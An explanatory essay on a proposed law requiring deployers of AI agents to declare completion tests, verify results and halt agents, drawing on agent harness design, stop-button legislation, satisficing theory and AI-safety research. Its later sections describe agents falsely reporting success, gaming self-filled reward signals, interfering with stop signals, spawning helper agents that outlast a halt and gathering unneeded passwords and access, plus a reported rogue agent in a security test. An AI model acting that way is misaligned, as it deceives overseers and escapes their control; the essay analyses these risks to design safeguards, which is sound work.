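# Mandatory completion criteria and stopping conditions for deployed AI agents

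## What the rule would require and how agents stop today

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through software tools towards a goal, with little supervision between steps. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* gave an early definition, covering systems that "can pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". People use agents to write software, answer customers, book travel and monitor servers.

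A proposed legal rule on mandatory completion criteria would require anyone who deploys an AI agent to state in advance what counts as finished, and to halt the agent once it reaches that point. Engineers already build several kinds of stop into agents, mostly to control cost, and some legislators want people to be able to shut AI systems down in an emergency. The proposed rule differs from both because it applies when an agent has done its job.

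The deployer is the person or organisation that puts an agent to work and sets its goal. The developer, which built the underlying AI, is often a different company. For example, a travel agency might deploy a booking agent that runs on a model developed by OpenAI. A run is one continuous period of an agent's work, from start to halt. A deployment is the arrangement under which a deployer uses an agent for a purpose. It may contain many runs, and it can continue after any one of them ends. If the travel agency's agent handles forty requests a day, each in its own run, those runs all belong to one deployment.

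### The agent loop and its exits

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model cannot book anything by itself. Engineers call the ordinary software around it the harness. *Loop and Graph Engineering*, a guide to building agents, lists connections to tools, permission boundaries, cost accounting, tests and retry mechanisms among the harness's usual parts.

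Suppose a deployer asks an agent to book a meeting room for twenty people on Friday for under £300. The harness sends the model this goal and a list of tools, say a venue search, a payment form and a calendar. The model produces a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The harness carries out the call and adds the result, perhaps a list of six rooms, to the text the model has received so far. It then runs the model on the longer text to get the next call. This cycle has no natural end, so the harness needs a rule for when to stop.

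The simplest such rule relies on the model. When the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it ("Your room is booked"), the harness treats the work as over. That is convenient, but it leaves the end of the run to the model's own report, and models sometimes report success on jobs they have not done. Harnesses can also end a run on other events:

| Event | What triggers it | State of the job |
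|---|---|---|
| Success confirmed | A check outside the model passes: the calendar holds a paid booking under £300 | Done |
| Step cap | The loop has gone round a set number of times | Usually unfinished |
| Budget spent | The allowance of time, money or tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies bill) has run out | Usually unfinished |
| No progress | Recent steps repeat one another or change nothing | Unfinished |
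| Fatal error | A tool fails for good, or the harness crashes | Unfinished |
| Cancellation | A person or another system orders a stop | Usually unfinished |

A stopping condition is any event that must end a run, so each of the six events can serve as one. The step cap and the budget are limits, which end the run whether or not the job is done. A halt for lack of progress is a futility stop, based on a judgement that further work is unlikely to succeed. Of the six, only confirmed success requires someone to define "done" beforehand.

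Standard software also leaves completion criteria to the developer. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) compares eight agent frameworks, which are kits of ready-made harness code, including LangGraph, OpenAI's Agents SDK and Amazon Bedrock. All eight supply step caps and timeouts, but none has built-in success criteria. Ye and Tan propose their own solution to that gap, formal contracts that bound an agent's work. A developer can program a success check on top of any of these frameworks, but one who accepts the defaults gets limits and no completion check.

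Developers do not always mention limits either. *The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of 35 developers of agent products, found that three had added timeouts for agents that failed to finish within the expected time or budget. Seven had constrained their agents' autonomy, for instance by having users confirm or revise the agents' actions. Some of the others may have relied on a framework's default cap and not mentioned it.

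A deployer can set a limit in the harness, which cuts the loop off, or tell the model how long to work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested the second method with a benchmark of 222 tasks in coding, computer use and research. It added a single instruction on how long to work, from about a minute to several days, and counted an agent as on time if it came within five percent of the requested time. OpenAI's Astra kept to the requested times, but Anthropic's Fable did not. The paper concludes that an agent may be capable of doing a job and still fail to keep to the time allowed for it. A legal limit that consisted of a sentence in the agent's instructions would therefore constrain some models and not others.

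### Four duties

The proposed rule would make the success check compulsory. It comes down to four duties for the deployer.

1. **Declare.** Before the run, the deployer writes down a completion test, a check whose passing means that the job is done. For work that can always go a little better, the deployer may instead declare a satisficing threshold, a level of result that is good enough and beyond which the agent is not to seek more.
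2. **Check.** A verifier, meaning a person or program separate from the agent, decides whether the result passes.
3. **Halt.** Once it passes, all action under the run ends. That includes sub-agents (further agents that the agent has started), scheduled jobs and pending operations.
4. **Record.** The deployer keeps the test, the verifier's decision and the time of the halt, so that a regulator or court can compare them later.

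For the meeting room, the test could be whether the calendar has an entry with the venue's confirmation number, a capacity of at least twenty and a price below £300. A few lines of code can check this. When the test passes, the harness closes the run and withdraws the agent's open enquiries at other venues.

Under these four duties alone, an agent that never passes its test would never have to halt and could lawfully run indefinitely. A workable law would also need to require a cap on time, steps or spending.

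### Completion and interruption in existing law

Existing law is mostly about interruption, which is a stop ordered from outside while the work is unfinished. Interruption depends on somebody noticing a problem, having the authority to act and having a working switch. A completion test needs none of this at the moment of stopping, because the deployer decided before the run began when the agent should stop. However, a badly written test will end the work too early or never.

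The best-known provision, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The high-risk category includes systems for hiring and credit scoring, but an agent that books meeting rooms would normally fall outside it. The duty does not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The new deadline is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to the law firm VdA.

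US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm. Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the power would apply in a "loss-of-control scenario", where a model takes a risky action its developer did not intend. The sponsors introduced the bill days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue in a security test and set off a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. The bill places its duties on developers, and an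 agent that does what its deployer intended but runs for a month longer than needed would not obviously count as a loss-of-control scenario.

In a wider survey, Oren Perez of Bar-Ilan University's law faculty examined thirty-nine AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding stopping requirements in seven (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Perez on the Law of Stop*, 2026). None of the thirty-nine fully specifies how to coordinate an interruption, what to preserve or when operation may resume. Perez argues that a stop button is of little use unless an institution decides who may press it and on what evidence. Agents are harder still to stop because several parties share control, and a stop at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere.

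Perez also had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening, there was no stop. Where no usable stop existed, the missing element was legal or institutional in four out of five cases. Stops probably work more often than the eighty percent figure suggests, because an agent halted in time is less likely to appear in a collection of harms.

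None of these sources describes a binding rule that requires a completion test. The European stop button, the American bill and the "emergency shutdown" that Perez cites from Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization all concern a stop that someone orders. Perez's abstract mentions no duty in any of the thirty-nine instruments to say when a job is finished. Such a duty could still exist, because Perez was studying interruption, and a survey of AI governance might not cover a rule for a single industry.

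### Zittrain's time to live

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, brought the idea that agents should have a built-in end into policy debate. His July 2024 article in *The Atlantic*, "We Need to Control AI Agents Now", called for standard ways for agents to wind down. A podcast that October, *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), explains the reasoning in more detail.

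Zittrain worried about agents that people start and then forget. Most services require customers to do something regularly to keep them running, such as pay a subscription. Each payment serves as a checkpoint and helps trace who is responsible. An agent whose owner has paid for ten years of computing in advance has no such checkpoint. Zittrain imagines someone spending $500 on an agent that makes a particular person miserable wherever they appear online. The buyer may drop the grudge within a week, but the harassment continues.

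The remedy comes from internet routing. Data crosses the internet in packets that pass from router to router, and a misconfigured network could send a packet in circles indefinitely. Each packet therefore carries a number, called its time to live, that limits how many hops it can make, and a router discards any packet that arrives with none left. Similarly, an agent would get a set number of steps and then stop until a human restarted it. Zittrain accepts that some kinds of agent might need more steps than others, and adds that a visible label would help, since people would question an agent allowed a million steps.

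Engineers have since worked out versions of this. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives every permission an agent holds a time to live, after which the system removes the permission. An agent that delegates work to another can shorten this time but not extend it, so no sub-agent's permission can outlast the original.

A time to live sets a limit on an agent but doesn't define when its task is complete. Most packets stop because they reach their address, and the hop count exists to stop the ones that don't. Zittrain's proposal likewise deals with agents that have got lost or that everyone has forgotten. The duty to declare a completion test supplies the equivalent of an address by defining when an agent has finished.

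### Runaway operation and open-ended goals

One reason for the rule is the cost of agents that nobody stops. In a frequently cited case from 2025, a loop between agents reportedly ran for eleven days and cost $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes the case in detail. A company called GetOnStack had four agents researching market data. One agent sent another a request for help, the second replied with a request for clarification, and the exchange kept repeating, with no cap on the number of rounds and no alert on spending.

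The evidence for this story is thin. Alex Goryachev traces it to an account by Teja Kusireddy, which the website TechStartups reported on 14 November 2025. Ye and Tan present it as fact at the start of their paper but add no evidence. GetOnStack was developing a product to prevent such failures, and ZenML warns that the account is partly a sales pitch. The weekly costs that ZenML reports are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400. They total about $25,700, which leaves about $21,000 of the headline sum unexplained. The story is believable because loops like this are easy to produce, but it rests on the company's own account.

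Even taken at face value, the account supports limits more than completion tests. The two agents never produced a result for a verifier to check, so a completion test would not have stopped them, but a cap of fifty rounds would have done so on the first day.

A smaller case fits the rule better. *Agentic Security* (2026), on the use of AI agents in penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system to find its weaknesses), describes a scan that normally finished within an hour but once ran for six. A single setting, rather than a malfunction, had let a search tool keep investigating with nothing to make it stop, and deep search tools run for as long as they are allowed to. A statement of how much searching was enough could have ended the run.

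The other reason for the rule is that some goals have no end point. An agent told to "get us the best possible deal on a room" can always ring another venue, and after booking one room it could still cancel it for a cheaper one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, which Zittrain also cites, takes this to the extreme with a machine that is given the task of making paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them. The thought experiment is about what a very capable system would have reason to do if its goal were unbounded. It isn't evidence that present agents behave this way, and most of them stop as soon as the model produces a closing message. But a limit doesn't fix the problem with an unbounded goal. With a cap of a hundred steps, an agent looking for the best possible deal has a reason to use all hundred, while one that only needs a room for under £300 can stop once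 it has booked one.

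## Which jobs have an end

An agent looking for a room for under £300 can stop once it finds one, because its deployer described a result that either exists or doesn't. Deployers can't describe every job that way. Keeping a server running is a standing job, meaning work that maintains a state of affairs and has no natural end. Economists and AI researchers worked out how to tell the two kinds of job apart long before anyone built agents on language models.

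### Tests, thresholds and limits

A completion test is a yes-or-no condition on the result. Let *s* be the state of the world at some moment in the run, including the bookings the agent has made and the files it has changed. Before the run, the deployer defines a function *C*, where *C*(*s*) = 1 if the job is done in state *s* and *C*(*s*) = 0 if it is not.

A satisficing threshold also needs a scale. The deployer chooses a measure *V* of how good a result is and a level *k*, and every result *s* with *V*(*s*) ≥ *k* is good enough. Any such threshold can serve as a completion test, because a result either meets it or doesn't. But some completion tests don't involve a scale, such as whether a tax return has reached the tax office.

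A limit, by contrast, bounds what the run uses up and ends it whatever *s* happens to be.

Suppose a deployer asks an agent to book a flight from Boston to Denver for under $400 and gives it thirty minutes. If the cheapest fare after thirty minutes is $430, the agent has reached its limit without finishing the job. If it books a $385 seat in the fourth minute, it has met its threshold, and under the proposed rule it must leave the remaining twenty-six minutes unused. A $5 cap on the agent's computing costs would also be a limit in this sense, but the $400 is not, because it describes the ticket.

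### Satisficing and aspiration levels

The idea of a good-enough result comes from the economist Herbert Simon. Economists in the 1950s commonly assumed that a rational person compares all the options and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon replied that there was no evidence that people could do the necessary calculations in any complex situation. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller has to accept or refuse each offer before seeing the next, so he takes the first one that reaches the acceptable price, or aspiration level, and stops searching. According to *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015), Simon named this way of choosing "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 paper and illustrated it with a model of foraging.

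According to Simon, a seller who finds $16,000 satisfactory but would prefer $25,000 may never get to choose between them, because the $16,000 buyer wants a reply now and the $25,000 buyer may never appear.

Simon also worked out the best acceptance price for a seller who knows the odds of each offer. Each day, it equals what the seller can expect to get by refusing today and choosing well afterwards, so the seller works backwards from the last day. Suppose the best offer each day is either $14,000 or $18,000, with equal chances, and the house must be sold by day three. Waiting for day three is worth $16,000 on average, so $16,000 is the acceptance price on day two. That makes day two worth ½ × $18,000 + ½ × $16,000 = $17,000, which is the acceptance price on day one. The seller should therefore accept less as the deadline gets closer. Few sellers know the odds this well, and Simon expected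 real sellers to start high, watch the offers and adjust.

A threshold is also easy to check, which matters for a law. Simon points out that once a plan meets the required level, nobody needs to find out whether a better one exists. A verifier can confirm from one receipt that a fare is under $400, but would have to search the market again to confirm that it was the lowest available. A threshold can also greatly reduce the searching required. Simon estimates that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences. In two positions that he tried, looking only for a clearly winning line meant examining fewer than a hundred.

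However, people's aspiration levels move. Simon thought they rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. In his 1978 Nobel lecture, he added that choosing with an adaptive level might in the long run be equivalent to optimal choice, once the resources spent on searching are counted. So over a series of choices, satisficing with a threshold that adjusts itself can come close to maximising. An agent told to beat last month's sales has a higher target after every good month. A threshold sets a fixed end only if the deployer chooses it before the run and the agent can't move it.

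Satisficing ends only the search for a good enough option, even with a fixed threshold. Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied programs that choose repeatedly among options with unknown rates of reward. In the standard version of satisficing they describe, the program stops exploring once it finds an option above its aspiration level, and then keeps choosing that option. An advertising agent built this way would stop testing new adverts once one sold well enough, but it would keep buying that advert. The proposed rule therefore needs its separate duty to halt.

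### Achievement goals and maintenance goals

Before language models, researchers often programmed agents with explicit goals, and had to specify when an agent should drop one. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) illustrates the two main kinds of goal with a Mars rover. An achievement goal is to reach some state, such as having performed an experiment, and the rover drops the goal when it gets there. A maintenance goal is to keep some state true indefinitely, such as having enough charge to drive back to base. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) gives a self-driving car's destination as an example of the first kind and a thermostat's temperature range as an example of the second.

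*Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) expresses two kinds of goal in temporal logic, a notation for statements about time. An achievement goal is ◇φ, "φ holds at some point", and a maintenance goal is □φ, "φ always holds". Only an achievement goal allows a completion test, because ◇φ is established as soon as φ holds once, while φ might always fail later and make □φ false.

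Some other goals in their scheme have an end. A perform goal is to carry out certain actions, regardless of the result, and a query goal is to find out whether something is true. An agent can also have a goal to maintain φ until some event ψ occurs, written φ U ψ.

An agent with a reactive maintenance goal waits for something to go wrong and then fixes it. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a robot that refuels whenever its fuel drops below a set level. The goal lapses when the tank is full and returns when fuel next runs low, so each refuelling has an end but the goal as a whole doesn't.

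### When an agent may drop a goal

An agent should persist through setbacks, but it should also be able to give up. *Intention is choice with commitment* (Cohen and Levesque, 1990) sets out the conditions under which an agent can drop a goal. Its central concept is the persistent goal, which *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) restates in slightly altered form. An agent has a persistent goal *p*, held for a reason *q*, if it believes that *p* is false, wants *p* to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that *p* is true, that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff call an agent "fanatically committed" if only the first two of these beliefs can make it drop the goal.

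In the flight example, *p* is that the traveller has a ticket for under $400 and *q* might be that there is a conference in Denver to attend. Levesque and colleagues note that *q* can also serve as an escape clause with an expiry date. Together these give four grounds for ending a run:

| What the agent comes to believe | Ground for ending the run | Flight example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is true | Success | The traveller has a ticket for $385 |
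| *p* will never be true | Futility | The airlines have sold every seat under $400 |
| *q* no longer holds | The purpose has gone | The organisers have cancelled the conference |
| The expiry date in *q* has passed | Limit | The thirty minutes are up |

Legislators would have to adapt the definition, because it sets out how long an agent must keep trying and the proposed rule is about when the agent must stop. The definition also depends on the agent's beliefs, so it allows an agent that wrongly believes it has booked a seat to drop the goal. To avoid this, the proposed rule relies on a verifier.

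Levesque and colleagues focus mainly on goals that two parties share. They imagine a driver, A, who leads another, B, until B knows the way home. If B recognises the road and pulls over to enjoy the view, A can't tell whether B now knows the way or has broken down. Under their definition of joint commitment, a party who discovers that the goal has been reached must then aim to let the other know. They use this to explain why contracts normally have concrete deliverables, and why it would be odd to hire someone merely to think about something. An agent's completion test should therefore rest on something the deployer can inspect, and a halt has to allow for a final report.

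That report only has to show that the goal was reached at some point because, as Levesque and colleagues observe, it may become false again. If the airline cancels the flight a week later, the run was still complete, and rebooking is a new job.

### Five jobs

**Fixing a named software fault** is a job with an end. Suppose an online shop charges sales tax twice whenever a customer uses a discount code. The deployer writes an automated check that places such an order and compares the total with the correct one. The check fails before the repair, and the job is done when it and all the shop's existing checks pass. "Remove every bug from the shop" has no such end, because nobody can write a check for a fault that nobody knows about.

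**Book a flight under $400.** The job is complete when there is a confirmed ticket in the traveller's name, for the right route and date, at a total price below $400. The agent may stop at $390 even if one more search would have found a $310 seat. A deployer who wants a cheaper fare can lower the threshold or turn the job into a perform goal, such as searching six named websites once and buying the cheapest fare under $400. The search then ends after the sixth site, and the deployer still gets much of the benefit of shopping around.

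**Answering customer mail** has no end, because new messages keep arriving. Work on a single message does end, but the deployer has to decide when. It could end when the agent has sent a reply, which is easy to check, but a wrong answer would pass. It could instead end when the customer's problem is solved, which is closer to what the company wants, but often only the customer knows, and many never write back. A compromise would be to count the job as done if the customer confirms or doesn't write again within seven days, though this can leave the job open for a week.

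Keeping a server running is a maintenance goal, so it has no completion test. "Keep the server up for 99.9 percent of March" combines a time limit with a standard of performance. The agent can't be sure of meeting the standard until March is nearly over, and the run then ends because the month does. A crash gives the agent an achievement goal, which it has met when the server has answered requests normally for, say, ten minutes. But much of the work lies outside such repairs. A good agent also clears a disk before it fills up, and no failure marks where that kind of work begins or ends.

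The job "raise revenue" can't be finished, because revenue could always be higher. The deployer could add a threshold, such as $110,000 in a month, but one unusual order might push the company past it by luck. When results vary by chance, the deployer should also set a required level of confidence. Reverdy and colleagues treat the threshold and the confidence level separately. They show that an agent that must identify the best option with certainty has to keep going back to the worse ones for as long as it runs. If it only needs an option within a margin ε of the best, with probability 1 − δ, it can stop after a finite number of trials. That number is on the order of log(1/δ)/ε², so halving the margin roughly quadruples the testing.

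A more basic problem with the revenue figure is that most companies would be glad of $120,000, so a threshold of $110,000 doesn't express what the deployer wants. The deployer could instead replace the abstract goal with tangible subgoals whose achievement people can observe, as Simon says organisations do. "Write to the 400 customers who left last year" has an end. But there is usually more than one possible subgoal, and the choice between them may be self-serving. In Milwaukee in the 1930s, Simon found that the two bodies managing the city's playgrounds agreed on their purpose but quarrelled over the budget. The public works administrator saw a playground as a green space to maintain, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place for supervised play. Nobody could measure how much a dollar spent on either added to the common purpose. An agent that chose its own subgoals for "raise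 revenue" would have the same latitude, so the deployer would do better to choose them.

### Cutting a standing job into episodes

Customer mail and server maintenance are among the most obvious uses for agents, so a rule that couldn't cover them would leave a large gap. One proposal is to divide such jobs into episodes, each a run with its own end. An episode could be one ticket (the record of a single customer's request) for mail, or an eight-hour shift for server maintenance.

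A ticket has its own completion test, however imperfect, but a shift simply ends at a set time. In van Riemsdijk and colleagues' notation, a shift has the form φ U ψ, where φ means that the server is up and ψ means that it is six o'clock. At six, a verifier can check the handover: whether the agent has closed each incident or listed it for the next run, and whether any of its sub-agents are still working.

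With episodes, the deployment continues after each run ends. Episodes also restore the regular checkpoint whose absence worried Zittrain. At the end of each one, pending operations close and a person can check the record before the next run starts. That check could become a formality, but so could any periodic review.

How far this counts as an ending depends on what carries over from one run to the next. A language model starts a new run with only the text that the harness gives it. If that text includes the same goal and a file of the previous run's plans, the series amounts to one long run with pauses. Simon's model of changing aspirations shows why the file matters. In that model, the aspiration level at any time depends on earlier levels and earlier results, so an agent can raise its own sales target only if it can read figures from earlier months.

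Simon also considered a chess game in which the players are paid every ten moves according to the pieces they still have. A player who looks only at the next payment would care only about protecting pieces. One who expects the game to continue would also care about the position on the board at the tenth move. Similarly, an agent whose aims extend past the end of its shift has a reason to prepare for the next one, for instance by keeping a login it no longer needs. Like Bostrom's paperclip example, this is an argument about incentives and doesn't show how present agents behave.

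Wiping the memory between episodes would remove that incentive but make the agent worse at its job. Customers would have to explain their problem again in every new ticket. A fault that slows the server by one percent per shift might never look serious in any one shift, so only an agent or person with several weeks of readings would catch it.

As a middle course, the deployer can carry over facts between runs but not aims. The deployer keeps customer histories and server readings where people can inspect them, and writes a new goal for each run. In practice, facts and aims are hard to separate. A note that a customer nearly bought the larger plan is a fact, but on the next run the agent may also read it as a suggestion to try again.

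## What a threshold limits and what it leaves open

A threshold gives an agent's work an end. Part of its appeal is the further hope that an agent with a modest target will also behave modestly on the way there. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The agent aims to reach the threshold and nothing beyond it.
2. Once it has reached the threshold, it gains nothing by acting further.
3. An agent that gains nothing by acting stops.
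4. A modest threshold takes only modest means to reach.

If all four held, an agent told to find a room for under £300 would book one in the ordinary way and then stop. The third is the easiest to fault, because an agent may neither gain nor lose by carrying on, in which case its goal gives it no reason to prefer stopping. The proposed rule covers this gap by separately requiring the agent to halt.

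### Checking without end

The second premise assumes that the agent knows when it has reached the threshold, but an agent can rarely be certain of that. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it always gains more by becoming surer that there are ten than by stopping, because it might have miscounted or its records might be wrong.

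Soares (2017), then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*. His example comes from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Filling one cauldron looks like a limited job, and the broom earns no extra score for extra water. But a broom that maximises its expected score will maximise the probability that the cauldron is full. If it is 99.9% sure and has resources to spare, it will use them to raise that probability, for instance by fetching more water in case there is a leak.

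Suppose a company's agent has to file 100 tax forms and is 99% sure that the tax office has received them all. It scores 1 if the office has all 100 and 0 otherwise, and it acts to maximize its expected score. If it stops now, its expected score is 0.99. Each further check has a 50% chance of finding any missing forms, which the agent can then resend. One check raises the expected score to 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995, and *n* checks raise it to 1 − 0.01 × 0.5ⁿ. The expected score keeps rising without reaching 1, so the agent always gains by checking again, even though the eleventh check adds only about 0.000005.

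A penalty for each check would eventually stop the agent from checking again. If the penalty were 0.001 on the same scale, the agent would make three checks and skip the fourth, which adds only 0.000625. The problem arises when the agent's score leaves out such penalties.

The deployer can also declare that 95% confidence is enough. The agent, already at 99%, then has to stop without another check. This relies on the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent would stop with forms missing. The requirement should also apply at a single moment. A comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) points out that an agent required never to let its expected result fall below the threshold could comply by blinding itself, since no bad news could then reach it.

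Alternatively, an outside signal can end the run. The harness could count the tax office's receipts and close the run at 100, however confident the agent is. But Soares warns that an agent which maximises its score will interfere with a stop signal if it can and if doing so would raise its score. It might also stop when ordered to but leave a second agent, which it started, to continue the job. The signal therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, and ending the run has to stop any agents it started.

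*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) reports experiments on much simpler agents that could control their own signal. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward was modelled on appetite, so relieving a need earned reward, up to a provable ceiling. In both tasks, the agents learned to relieve the need and end the episode without solving the task, even though solving it was the best choice in every setting the researchers checked. Agents did worse with a signal they could fill themselves than with no signal, but a modest penalty for resetting it was enough to get them working on the task again. The ceiling limited how much reward an agent could collect, but it didn't make the agent solve the task to get that reward.

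### Two plans that pass the same test

An agent that stops promptly may still have reached its threshold in a way its deployer doesn't want. Suppose the deployer of the tax agent accepts any plan with at least a 95% chance of getting all 100 forms to the tax office by Friday. In one plan, the agent files them through the company's ordinary account. In the other, it first gets administrator rights over the payroll system and two employees' passwords, in case some forms need correcting. The extra access helps with corrections but takes a morning to get, so both plans have a 95% chance of success. The threshold therefore gives the agent no reason to prefer the first plan, and a completion test that counts receipts would accept either one.

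Raising the confidence level at which an agent may stop checking can also increase the access it needs. Suppose the agent can reach at most 95% confidence with an ordinary account, but could reach 99% by starting a day earlier and gathering more access. A deployer who requires 98% has then ruled out the plan that uses only the ordinary account.

Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that a system optimising a score that depends on only some of the variables it can affect will often set the others to extreme values. In the tax example, the number of passwords the agent holds is one of those other variables. An agent that only has to reach a threshold has less reason to push such a variable to an extreme, but the threshold does not prevent it from doing so.

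### Armstrong's argument

The first premise, that the agent aims at the threshold and nothing more, also depends on how the agent works. Armstrong argues that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser, meaning an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected result. Armstrong's satisficer has a measure *U*, such as the number of paperclips, and accepts any action that brings the expected value of *U* up to a target. The argument rests on an inequality:

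E(*U*, if an agent maximising *U* exists) ≥ E(*U*, if an agent satisficing *U* exists)

Unlike a satisficer, a maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected *U*. A satisficer with a complicated job could therefore rewrite itself as a maximiser and leave the job to its new self. If rewriting is easy, this may take less effort than any other acceptable plan.

A comment on the post gives an example in which rewriting is the only acceptable plan. Sally, a satisficer with a target of nine paperclips, enters a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, she is offered nine, but she can get ten by refusing them. As a satisficer she would take the nine, so her expected total before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which misses her target. As a maximiser she would refuse them and get ten, so her expected total would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10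 = 9. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

The argument assumes that the agent can easily modify itself, that nobody has effectively forbidden it to do so, and that other agents do not penalise maximisers. Even then, the inequality shows only that becoming a maximiser is one acceptable option. It gives a satisficer that already has an acceptable plan no reason to switch.

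Armstrong's argument also requires *U* to keep counting beyond the target. Another commenter objected that a proper satisficer's measure would stop at nine. With such a cap, Sally's ten paperclips count as nine, she can expect 8.5 either way, and rewriting gains her nothing. Armstrong replied that an agent with a capped measure is already a maximiser of that measure. Such an agent would have the same reason as the broom to keep checking. Building the threshold into the measure therefore replaces Armstrong's problem with the checking problem.

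The two designs also treat risk differently. A gamble with a 95% chance of filing all 100 forms and a 5% chance of filing none meets a target of 95 expected forms. If the measure stops counting at 95 forms, that gamble is worth only 0.95 × 95 = 90.25, so the agent would prefer to file 95 for certain.

Commenters also suggested that a satisficer could build a maximiser as a helper instead of modifying itself into one. The helper might then keep working after the satisficer had reached its threshold. The satisficer would only need the ability to start another agent with an open-ended goal.

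### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a design that limits how unusual an agent's plans can be. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the proposal, which Taylor published the following year. The design starts from a base distribution, which gives each possible action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. A *q*-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks an action from that part at random, weighted by the original probabilities.

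If *D*(*a*) is the base probability of action *a*, the quantilizer picks *a* with a probability of at most *D*(*a*)/*q*. Suppose that actions cause harm that the score doesn't measure. The expected harm is the sum of each action's harm times its probability. Since no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*, neither does the expected harm.

Suppose a record contains 1,000 equally likely plans that human clerks have used to file the tax forms. In one, a clerk took a colleague's password, which later cost the company £50,000. This plan also has the highest score because it filed the forms fastest.

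| How the agent chooses | Chance of taking the password | Expected hidden cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a clerk at random | 0.1% | £50 |
| 0.1-quantilizer (picks from the best 100 plans) | 1% | £500 |
| 0.01-quantilizer (picks from the best 10 plans) | 10% | £5,000 |
| Maximiser | 100% | £50,000 |

A quantilizer also has some protection against Armstrong's argument. MIRI points out that maximising may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If the base distribution makes handing the job to a maximiser very unlikely, a quantilizer will seldom do it. It will also seldom check the forms a thousand times, because few clerks would do that.

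A quantilizer's protection is only as good as its base distribution, and MIRI reports that quantilizers do badly when they must choose repeatedly. Picking from the top 10% makes a harmful choice at most 10 times as likely as it was under the base distribution, but this bound applies to each choice separately. Over three successive steps, a harmful sequence could become up to 1,000 times as likely. An agent could pick a whole plan at once instead, but it would then need a base distribution over whole plans.

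Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the guarantee holds only if there is a limit on how much better an action can be than its score suggests. If actions can be both much better and much worse than their scores suggest, only straightforward imitation of the human examples has a guarantee.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple games in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for instance, a program could score highly by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. Programs trained to maximise the score exploited this difference in all three games, and quantilizers did better by the designer's standard. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of people in only one game, in which a simulated figure had to hop forward. They did somewhat worse than imitation in pinball, the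 only game for which the theory offered a guarantee. Imitation also avoided the worst behaviour, often with better results than quantilizing.

### Aspiration-based agents

Another approach gives the agent a range of acceptable outcomes across several measures. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent of this kind. The deployer specifies an aspiration set, which contains the acceptable combinations of expected totals. One example is buying ten pieces of fruit, oranges or apples, for at most €1 each. The agent accepts any combination in the set and doesn't try to improve on it.

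The algorithm first calculates which expected totals the agent can still reach from each state. At every step it chooses actions and sets a new aspiration for the next state, so that the average over all outcomes stays inside the original set. Suppose there is a single measure, the agent needs an expected total of 6, and one action would leave it unable to get below 8. It can take that action with probability 0.6 and otherwise take one that leaves it unable to get above 3, because 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.

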